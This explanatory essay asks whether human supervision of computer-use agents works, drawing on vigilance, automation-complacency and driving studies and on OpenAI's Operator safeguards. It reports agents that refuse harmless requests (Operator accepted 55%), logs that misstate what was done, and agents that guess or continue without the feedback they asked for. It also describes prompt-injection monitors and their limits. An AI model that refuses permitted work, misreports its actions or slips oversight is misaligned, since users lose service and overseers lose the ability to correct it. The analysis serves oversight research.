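# Does human supervision of computer-use agents work when attention is split between the agent's account and the screen?

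## Computer-use agents and the ways people supervise them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a screen and clicking, typing and scrolling, as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as booking a flight or filing an expenses claim, and the agent uses whatever websites and programs the goal requires. For several decades, researchers have built software that operates an interface for its user. The current kind runs on large language models that can interpret images, and it reached the public in 2024 and 2025. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine agents, including Anthropic's computer use tool, OpenAI's Operator and Google DeepMind's Project Mariner.

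Computer-use agents can spend money, send messages and delete files, so their makers usually rely on the user to supervise them. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes that assurance as a typical case of treating a person's presence as a safeguard. Whether the user can exercise that control depends on what they see while the agent works, which is usually a column of text and a moving picture of the screen at the same time.

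### The loop

The agent receives individual screenshots rather than a continuous view of the screen. After each screenshot, it writes some text about what the screen shows and what to do next, then issues an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. The surrounding software executes the action and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

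*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, written π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). The action *a* at step *t* depends on the agent's internal state *h*, which it updates during the run, the current observation *o*, the user's goal *g* and the constraints *c* that the user has set. Most of the trouble comes from *o*. A screenshot shows only part of the relevant state, and it may be out of date by the time the agent clicks, because a window has opened or a page has finished loading. The agent's memory is also short. In the *OS-Omni* tests of nine models (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), each agent received by default the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, with their screenshots.

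In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people using Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, the task "Add a Hawaiian Pizza from TangleTown to my cart." A run might go as follows. The agent starts with an empty browser, writes that it will look for the restaurant, types the name into a search box, and clicks a result in the next screenshot. A pop-up offers delivery or pickup, which the user never mentioned, so the agent picks one. It scrolls to the pizza and clicks it, and a form requires a size. The agent picks a size too, then clicks the button to add the pizza to the cart. If the page is slow, the next screenshot still shows an empty cart, and the agent may click the button again.

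Nothing in that sequence is difficult, but it contains two guesses about the user's wishes and one chance to order two pizzas.

### What the user sees

Magentic-UI has a layout typical of these products. A text panel shows the task, the planned steps, a line for each action, and a summary after each group of actions. The agent's running text about its plan, reasons and actions is called its narration. The other panel shows the live view, which is a picture of the browser the agent is using, and screenshots that the system saves at regular intervals. An icon beside a line of text opens the matching screenshot. The trace is the stored record of the whole run (plan, action descriptions, summaries and screenshots).

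The narration panel keeps earlier text, so a user who looks away can scroll back, though they have more to read the longer they were away. The live view shows only the current screen, so a user who spends ten seconds reading the narration misses ten seconds of the screen, except for anything captured in saved screenshots.

Agents also work at uneven speeds. Slowness was a major complaint among the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and eight of them wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. Newer agents can also be too fast. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it fills out forms and moves across web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Long jobs still take it a long time. Users may therefore face waits long enough that they want to leave, interrupted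 by bursts of action too quick to follow.

The panels can also show conflicting information. One participant in the pizza task extended the order to include garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

### Forms of supervision

In plan review, the agent proposes a list of steps before it acts, and the user edits the list, for instance to make the agent buy museum tickets from the museum's own site instead of a reseller. Passi and Singh classify this as "steering," along with spending limits, restricted file access and other boundaries that the user sets in advance. Reviewing a plan takes little attention, but the user cannot plan for everything the agent will find on the pages. For example, the step "Add the pizza to the cart" does not specify a size.

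In watch mode, the user is expected to follow the agent's actions as they happen and stop it if something goes wrong. This is the most demanding arrangement because the user has to pay steady attention to a process that mostly goes well, which pilots and drivers are known to do badly.

A confirmation prompt is the agent's request for approval before a particular action, typically a payment or a deletion. Its advantage is that it needs the user's attention only at certain moments, but the system chooses those moments. If an agent selects the wrong delivery date on one page and asks for approval of the payment three pages later, the user catches the mistake only if the prompt happens to show the date. Frequent prompts also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count approval fatigue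 among the reasons why a human presence does not amount to reliable oversight.

In a takeover, the user operates the browser directly, perhaps to enter a password or get past a page where the agent is stuck, and then hands control back. Cheng and colleagues list takeover alongside pausing, demonstrating a step and reverting to an earlier one. These controls all let a person act on a problem but don't help them find it.

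In the remaining form of supervision, the user reviews the trace after the agent has finished. The user can do this at their own pace, but traces are long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents produced 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Review also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to interpret their outputs, intervene and override them. This requirement starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, under amendments described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

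### What it means for supervision to work

With a stop button and a live view, a person can in principle supervise an agent. Whether that supervision works depends on four steps that an experimenter can test.

The person has to notice the error. An experimenter can measure this by planting errors in a run and counting how many the watcher reports and how often the watcher raises a false alarm. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, which is difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked, and one participant noticed a mistake and decided it was acceptable.

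Users then have to understand the problem well enough to say what went wrong and where. A user who only senses that something is wrong can stop the agent but cannot tell it what to do differently.

Supervisors have to intervene before the agent takes a step that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or sending a message. The relevant measure is the gap between the error and the first such step. In a shopping task, that gap may be several minutes or a single click.

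Finally, supervision must take less effort than the task is worth. Delegating saves time only if instructing the agent, supervising it and repairing its mistakes take less time than doing the task by hand. Short tasks leave almost no time for supervision. People needed an average of 201 seconds for the tasks in *OS-Omni*, so a user who supervises for three and a half minutes on a task of that length has lost time even if the agent makes no mistake. Longer supervision could still be worthwhile for users who delegate for other reasons, such as disliking the task or being unable to do it.

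Passi and Singh also name four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. These resemble the four steps, but they are conditions a person needs rather than results one can count. Observation and knowledge allow a person to notice and understand, and control allows them to intervene. Passi and Singh mainly complain that builders supply the means of intervention and neglect the rest, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

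They do not list effort as a separate component, although they acknowledge that an agent loses much of its practical value if every action needs review. Effort should be tested separately, because otherwise an arrangement could count as a success while consuming all the time it was meant to save. The four steps also give no credit to control exercised in advance. A spending cap that makes a ruinous purchase impossible leaves the supervisor with nothing to notice, which is surely a good outcome.

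Their evidence is narrower than their conclusions. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, and the team there examined outputs and logs afterwards and did not watch the agents continuously. Their argument about live monitoring therefore rests largely on other people's research, and applying it to someone buying groceries is a plausible inference.

### How often the agents fail

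How much a supervisor has to catch depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Measured error rates vary widely with task length and scoring method.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) presents 108 long tasks on real desktop systems. One is an expenses claim in which the agent must find the right amount among messy receipts and react to an email that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes.

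OpenAI later published a much higher figure. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. The two numbers measure different things. As Epoch AI explains, full completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task, of which there are about 27 on average, whereas the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. OpenAI's figure is a partial score, and it comes from a subset of the tasks. The tracker Steel.dev sets the two measures side by side:

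| Agent | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | Simular AI | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks | none listed | 72.6% |

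These rows can't be strictly ranked because versions of the benchmark differ, companies ran most of the tests on their own products, and both Snorkel AI and Simular AI helped create the benchmark. The best agents of autumn 2026 probably complete about a third of such tasks in full, perhaps slightly more. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, but the launch results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover office work, law, science and coding, and include no OSWorld score.

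For a supervisor, the gap between the two columns matters more than either column alone. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of tasks. If those earned full credit, the tasks it failed must have earned about 54% on average. So the typical failure is a job about half done correctly, which is harder to spot than one that failed at the start. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents fail because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway, skip verification, and guess when they should ask the user. Clumsy clicking is seldom the cause. The guessing undermines any form of supervision that relies on the agent to ask for help.

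Agents do better on shorter tasks. *OS-Omni*, published in November 2026, contains 300 tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web, and scores only the final state of the system. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 68.5% across platforms, compared with 77.3% for people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before. On web tasks, the category closest to online shopping, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and the human group 76.9%. No agent scored above 41.7% on iPhones. Given the human scores, a supervisor may be no better at the task than the agent.

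Even someone watching the live view closely would miss some of the errors that Shen and colleagues describe. In one common type, the screen looks correct, but the agent never saved the change or saved it in the wrong form. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a simulated travel service, another agent made five confirmed bookings, including one duplicate, and left out a booking the user had requested. Each confirmation page would have looked like progress on its own.

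## What experiments on cockpits and cars found about monitoring automation

Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how well people supervise machines. Most of the evidence comes from radar operators, simulated cockpits and cars. It covers noticing an error and understanding that it calls for action, the two steps of supervision on which the others depend.

### Watching for rare events

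During the Second World War, British airmen patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. Though well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with many other tasks confirmed it. The decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

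Tiredness is only part of the explanation. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a watcher's ability to tell a signal from the background and their willingness to report one. In many experiments, ability held steady while willingness fell, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were and began to want stronger evidence. Ability declined mainly when the task was demanding, such as when signals were faint, events came quickly, or people had to hold information in memory. Supervising an agent is probably demanding in this way, since the user has to remember what they asked for and compare each screen with it.

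The review also reports that people detect fewer signals when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In an agent's run, the harmless events are the correct clicks, and an error may stay on the screen for less than four seconds.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, but leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. They also install an automatic controller because it does the work better than a person, then ask the person to check that it works properly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates both points and adds that the operator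 often gets little support for the leftover tasks.

She argued against relying on the operator as a monitor, starting from Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of her paper, quotes the passage in connection with self-driving cars.

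Taking over from automation is also difficult. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation and is probably out of practice. When the computer weighs more information than a person can, or does so faster, the person can't check its decisions step by step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

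Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment. It explains why a monitor might do badly but not how badly, or under what conditions.

### Why people check a steady machine less

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes the design as used with 24 adults.

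Each participant did two tasks by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and switching pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. The computer did a third task, watching four gauges and correcting any pointer that moved out of position. Sixteen such malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

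For some participants the automation had constant reliability, catching either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The varying group was soon detecting more than 80% of the automation's failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the averages as 82% for the varying group and 33% for the constant group.

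Within the constant group, people whose automation failed seven times every ten minutes did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation failed twice. What mattered was that the automation's reliability never changed, so the usual summary, that reliable machines make people careless, is not quite accurate. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of something on first meeting it and repetition then fixes that view. On this account, periods of low reliability keep people from settling on a fixed view of the automation.

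Outside the range they tested, high reliability probably reduces checking too. Failures become rarer, and the vigilance experiments show that people miss more signals when signals are rare. Each check that finds nothing also gives people a reason to look elsewhere next time. A person who has to hold a joystick steady has good reason to glance only rarely at gauges that are usually right, although they may then miss the times when the gauges are wrong. Researchers call this reduced checking "automation complacency", a term that makes it sound like a moral failing.

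In another condition, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Complacency in this simulation therefore depended on having other tasks. This matters for agents because people usually delegate to them in order to do something else.

The study was small, and its instructions encouraged participants to focus on the manual tasks. Even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight, far worse than any automation in a real cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this.

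### Drivers who looked and did not act

In these experiments, a missed failure might mean that the person was looking elsewhere. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tracked where people looked. They put 106 Volvo employees in a car that steered itself and followed another car round a Swedish test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

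The first 30 drivers received only a general instruction to supervise, and their car braked by itself for the object. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. These drivers had much more help. The car warned them when they looked away too long, and it warned some of them if they took their hands off the wheel. Sixteen read a manual about the system's limits and their duty to intervene. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road and included a video of this happening. The warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object.

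| Preparation | Warnings | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training session | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

The groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign that holding the wheel helped.

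In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video of the same 76 drivers. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, 95% had expected the car to deal with the object, and about half never began to steer. One said he did nothing "because I trusted the car." These drivers saw the bag but misjudged whose job it was to avoid it, and a device that tracked only their gaze would have classed them as attentive.

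Some drivers hit the bag even after experiencing an earlier fault. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them let it drift, and fifteen minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag.

All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust. But the drivers gave those ratings afterwards, and those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't intervened. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association rather than a cause.

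There are other reasons to be careful with the 28%. The drivers worked for the manufacturer and knew they were in an experiment, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The study also had no comparison group that met the same object while driving manually. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that did make this comparison, drivers began to respond to hazards later with the automation on. Longer experience may make matters worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that drivers' attention lapsed as they got used to such systems.

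### Reading and watching at once

The Volvo drivers had one scene to watch, whereas a person supervising an agent has to follow both the agent's written account and the screen, and work out how they relate.

In experiments published in 1991 and 1992, the educational psychologists Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied people learning from two sources that make sense only together, such as a diagram and a separate set of notes. The learner reads a sentence, holds it in memory, searches the diagram for the part it describes, then returns to the text. Searching and remembering use mental capacity that the learner needs for understanding. People learned better when Chandler and Sweller placed each note on the diagram, next to the part it described. The researchers called the difficulty of combining separate sources the split-attention effect. When the diagram was clear on its own, people did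 better without the notes.

They later found the same thing with software manuals. Trainees who studied a manual with pictures of the screen built into it, and did not use the computer, learned more than trainees who switched between an ordinary manual and a working computer.

Unlike a learner's diagram, a live view keeps changing while the user reads, so the user has to remember both the picture and the sentence and work out which sentence belongs to which picture.

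Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which he developed largely for cockpit design, helps explain which combinations of tasks are worst. He proposes that people have several limited pools of mental capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. The pools differ by sense (sight or hearing), by type of material (verbal or spatial) and by stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Narration is verbal and the live view is largely spatial, so the two should interfere less than two columns of text would. But both need sharp central vision, and the eyes can point at only one of them. The theory implies that spoken narration would help by leaving the eyes free. The National Academies review offers some support, since people detect more when the same signal reaches both eye and ear, though a beep with a flash is much simpler than a running commentary.

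The same review reports mixed results on watching several displays. In a 1963 experiment by Harry Jerison, people monitored three displays and their detection declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed signals throughout. A second panel may therefore lower a supervisor's performance from the start, whether or not that performance worsens over time.

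Chandler and Sweller measured learning, where text that repeats the picture is a waste. A supervisor, however, can use the repetition, because a mismatch between the agent's account and the screen is evidence of an error, as with the log that listed three items when the cart held two. But to find the mismatch, the supervisor has to mentally combine the two sources, which was the work that made learning harder in the experiments. A supervisor who gives up and watches only one panel, a form of attentional tunnelling, avoids this effort but can no longer compare the two.

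### What carries over to computer-use agents

The largest difference is that users have more time. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds, whereas a user can pause an agent for as long as they like, reread the narration and look at the page. This gives them the time to get oriented that Bainbridge's operators needed. Many of the agent's actions are also reversible, so a user who notices a minute late that the agent chose the wrong pizza can remove it from the cart. Poor vigilance is tolerable for reversible actions, but not for payments or sent messages. Pausing also only helps a user who suspects a problem. Most of the drivers who hit the bag believed that the car was about to deal with it, and a user who believes the same of an agent has no reason to pause it.

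Many web tasks take only a few minutes, so the vigilance decrement matters less for them than for runs of 40 minutes or more. Complacency is more likely than the vigilance decrement to affect these short tasks, because it can build up across runs. If the result on varying reliability holds outside the laboratory, people may supervise an agent that occasionally makes visible mistakes better than one that is equally unreliable but looks steady.

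The laboratory tasks were easier than supervising an agent in one respect, because participants knew in advance what a fault looked like. A gauge pointer was either out of position or not. The user of an agent has to decide what counts as an error, for example whether a medium pizza does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this user is also pursuing their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

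Agent users are also untrained. Pilots learn how their automation's modes work and fail, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. It is unclear how much training would help agent users, since more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers hit the object even after half an hour of explicit instruction. Loss of skill seems a smaller worry for everyday tasks such as ordering a pizza, which few people will forget how to do. Lack of skill is a more serious problem when people delegate work they have never learned to do, because they are poorly equipped to check it.

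A similar test on a track gives some support to Bainbridge's preference for alarms over watching. The car asked the driver to take over before a road-work zone came into view, and every driver did so in good time. A confirmation prompt is the nearest equivalent for an agent, but approval fatigue makes it less effective, and agents often guess when they should ask.

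## OpenAI's Operator and the cost of watching an agent work

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers to its Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. Operator worked in a remote browser, and OpenAI suggested using it to order groceries, fill in forms and book tickets. It combined most of the forms of supervision, including a watch mode that was compulsory on some websites.

### What each safeguard was for

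Operator handed the browser to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the system took no screenshots while the user typed. The handover therefore kept secrets from the model, but it was not a way to catch the model's mistakes. Operator also returned control to the user when it got stuck.

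The other safeguards dealt with harmful requests, mistakes by the model and hostile websites. A hostile site can attempt a prompt injection, which is text on a page or in an email that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

To measure how often the model made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

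Confirmation prompts were the main defence against such mistakes. On 607 test tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI also claims that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation. The two figures are so close that the second probably assumes users catch every mistake they are asked about. Nobody measured whether users would read the prompts. If a prompt includes the recipient's name for an email, the user has a fair chance of spotting a wrong one. In one of OpenAI's examples, though, Operator says it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them, and the user has to look at the screen to check the selection.

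Operator refused some tasks altogether, including bank transactions, stock trades and decisions on job applications. It refused 94% of such high-risk tasks in a test with synthetic examples. This caution also led it to refuse harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, Operator accepted only 55% of them, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

Watch mode covered email and financial sites, where a mistake could do more damage or expose private information. Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI did not report how many errors users caught this way. A user can be active on the page without paying attention, and in the Volvo experiment even eye tracking did not ensure that drivers acted. Watch mode also had less to guard against on a bank's website, because Operator already refused most transactions there.

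OpenAI used a second model to monitor for prompt injections and pause the run when it detected a suspicious screen, which is close to the automatic alarm that Bainbridge recommended. In tests, the monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. However, its success depended on prior exposure to similar attacks. After testers found new ones in a single session, OpenAI had to update the monitor to raise its detection rate from 79% to 99%.

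### Sitting with a slow agent

Futurism quoted a Reddit user who found Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed to. Futurism's writer added that people might have to sit and watch the agent struggle, and compared this to supervising a grandparent on Facebook. One user's account can't show how common these problems were, but each makes the other worse, because a user can leave a slow agent alone only if it reliably asks for help.

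OpenAI's launch page also encouraged people to run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp. Neither task would normally trigger watch mode, but anyone who did this could watch at most one of them properly.

### When delegation pays

The expected cost of a delegated task to the user, in minutes, is

T = s + w + p × m × C

Here *s* is the time to set up the task and *w* is the time spent watching or answering prompts. In the last term, which covers mistakes, *p* is the chance that a run goes wrong, *m* is the share of errors the user misses, and *C* is the harm from a missed error, converted into minutes.

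Suppose a task takes five minutes by hand, while the agent takes one minute to set up and 12 minutes to run. A user who watches the whole run spends 13 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand even if the agent makes no mistakes. If the user only sets up the agent and answers two confirmation prompts of 20 seconds each, they spend about 1.7 minutes.

Suppose that 10% of runs go wrong, and that a user who watches catches 80% of the errors while a user who only answers prompts catches 40%. Over 100 runs, the watcher misses two errors and the other user misses six. Catching those four extra errors takes about 1,133 more minutes of the user's time, or about 283 minutes per error. Watching is therefore worth the extra time only when a missed error is worse than losing about 283 minutes.

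| Method | User's time | Runs with a missed error | Total if a missed error costs 30 minutes | Total if it costs 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, without mistakes | 5 min | 0% | 5 min | 5 min |
| Two confirmations | 1.7 min | 6% | 3.5 min | 19.7 min |
| Watching throughout | 13 min | 2% | 13.6 min | 19 min |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why watching is hard to justify for a short task. Confirmations take the least total time, including time lost to errors, if a missed error sets the user back less than about 56 minutes. Above that, doing the task by hand takes the least time, and watching is never the fastest option. This assumes that people make no mistakes. If a user working by hand made an unnoticed error 5% of the time, watching would become the best choice once an error set the user back more than 283 minutes.

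For someone who values an hour at $30, 283 minutes is worth about $140. A wrong pizza order costs much less than that, while a confidential email sent to the wrong person could cost much more. This supports OpenAI's decision to require users to watch the agent on email and financial sites rather than everywhere. But when an error could be that expensive, most people would do better to spend five minutes sending the email themselves.

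The assumed error rate of 10% is close to the 13 errors OpenAI found in 100 tasks. Counting only the five serious ones would halve the assumed rate and double the threshold, to more than nine hours. Errors that the user catches also take time to fix, so strictly speaking the threshold applies to the extra time lost when an error is missed rather than caught.

The catch rates are the weakest part of the example because OpenAI's figures do not include them, although a later experiment used Operator to test what people notice when its text and screen appear side by side. If a prompt appears 92% of the time, a user has to spot the error in about 43% of the prompts to catch 40% of all errors. Usage data from coding agents give some idea of how routinely people approve such prompts.

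### Where the argument weakens

The comparison changes if the user can't do the task alone. Someone who cannot use a keyboard or mouse doesn't have the option of doing it in five minutes, and may find 13 minutes of watching worthwhile. That person can also judge the agent's work as well as anyone. A user who can't read the website's language needs the agent just as much but will miss many of its mistakes. If users catch no more errors by watching than by answering confirmations, the extra 11 minutes are wasted.

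A faster agent helps too. If the agent took two minutes instead of 12, watching would take three minutes in all, less than doing the task by hand. Watching would then take the least time overall of the three methods if a missed error lost the user between 33 and 100 minutes. But a faster agent leaves less time to notice errors. If the speed reduced the watcher's catch rate from 80% to 60%, either confirmations or manual work would always take less time overall than watching.

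Users could save more time on long tasks. If the times reported for skilled people and GPT-6 Astra on *OSWorld 2.0* are typical, a user could watch an entire run and still save nearly an hour. But agents don't fully complete most such tasks, so the user would have to repair most runs. The user would probably also become worse at noticing errors before the run ended.

People may not need to give the agent their full attention. If a user folds laundry while glancing at the screen, and this takes a quarter of the attention of full watching, the 12 minutes count as three. The total then falls to four minutes, slightly less than doing the task by hand. If the user still caught 80% of errors, watching this way would be better than confirmations once a missed error wasted about 58 minutes.

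That catch rate is optimistic, because having other tasks made people neglect the gauges in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues. Operator's watch mode prevented the most obvious kind of multitasking by pausing the run when the user left the page.

The example probably also understates the drawbacks of confirmations. A prompt may take 20 seconds to answer, but it interrupts whatever the user was doing. If each interruption took two minutes, including the time to get back to work, delegating the task would take five minutes and save nothing. An agent that waits for an answer also finishes later, which matters for concert tickets but not much for a weekly grocery order.

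### What replaced watch mode

OpenAI kept watch mode for its next agents but added features that made it easier to leave them unattended. ChatGPT agent, which incorporated Operator in July 2025, narrated its work on screen. It could also notify users on their phones when it finished, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). In the same announcement, the company said it would continue to adjust how much oversight it required from users.

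Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company might revisit this requirement. The card reports a confirmation rate of 91.0% for the new agent, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

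Those last figures weaken the case for constant watching. If a prompt always appears before a payment, the user has a chance to stop the payment without watching the whole run, but still needs to notice earlier mistakes that the prompt doesn't show. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents, also notes that the agent could in some cases continue without the feedback it had asked for.

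In October 2025, OpenAI put the agent into its own web browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said the agent paused to make sure users were watching on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions." *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, also from OpenAI, still listed this safeguard in June 2026. Atlas also had trouble with long automated tasks, which tended to stop after a few minutes, according to reviewers cited in Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

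By then, OpenAI's coding agent Codex could already operate apps on a locked Mac. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that the feature, released in May 2026, lets Codex work with the screen off, on instructions from the user's phone. Codex asks permission before it uses each new app, but users can choose "Always allow."

On a locked Mac, Codex does almost the reverse of watch mode, which paused Operator on sensitive sites when the user went away. Codex covers every display while it works and locks the computer again if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes these measures, which protect the Mac from passers-by but also prevent anyone sitting in front of it from watching the run. The same instructions advise users to "stay present for sensitive flows," but users can ignore this advice.

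ChatGPT Work followed in July 2026. It can spend hours on a project, operate a computer in the background and run scheduled tasks while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) also introduced auto-review, in which a model examines important actions involving connected tools before they happen. OpenAI claims that auto-review blocked every attempt to extract protected data in its own adversarial tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. Those tests did not measure whether auto-review catches ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong size of shoe.

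OpenAI announced on the same day that it would shut down Atlas on 9 August (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). By September it had also withdrawn ChatGPT agent.

Operator's closest successor is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. In July, OpenAI told users to use it only on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. OpenAI has since added support for signed-in sites, and now suggests using the cloud browser to compare utility plans or reconcile invoices in accounting software. Users can close their computers while it works. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or approval for an action with serious consequences, rather than requiring users to watch. If it gets stuck, it prompts the user to take over from a phone or computer.

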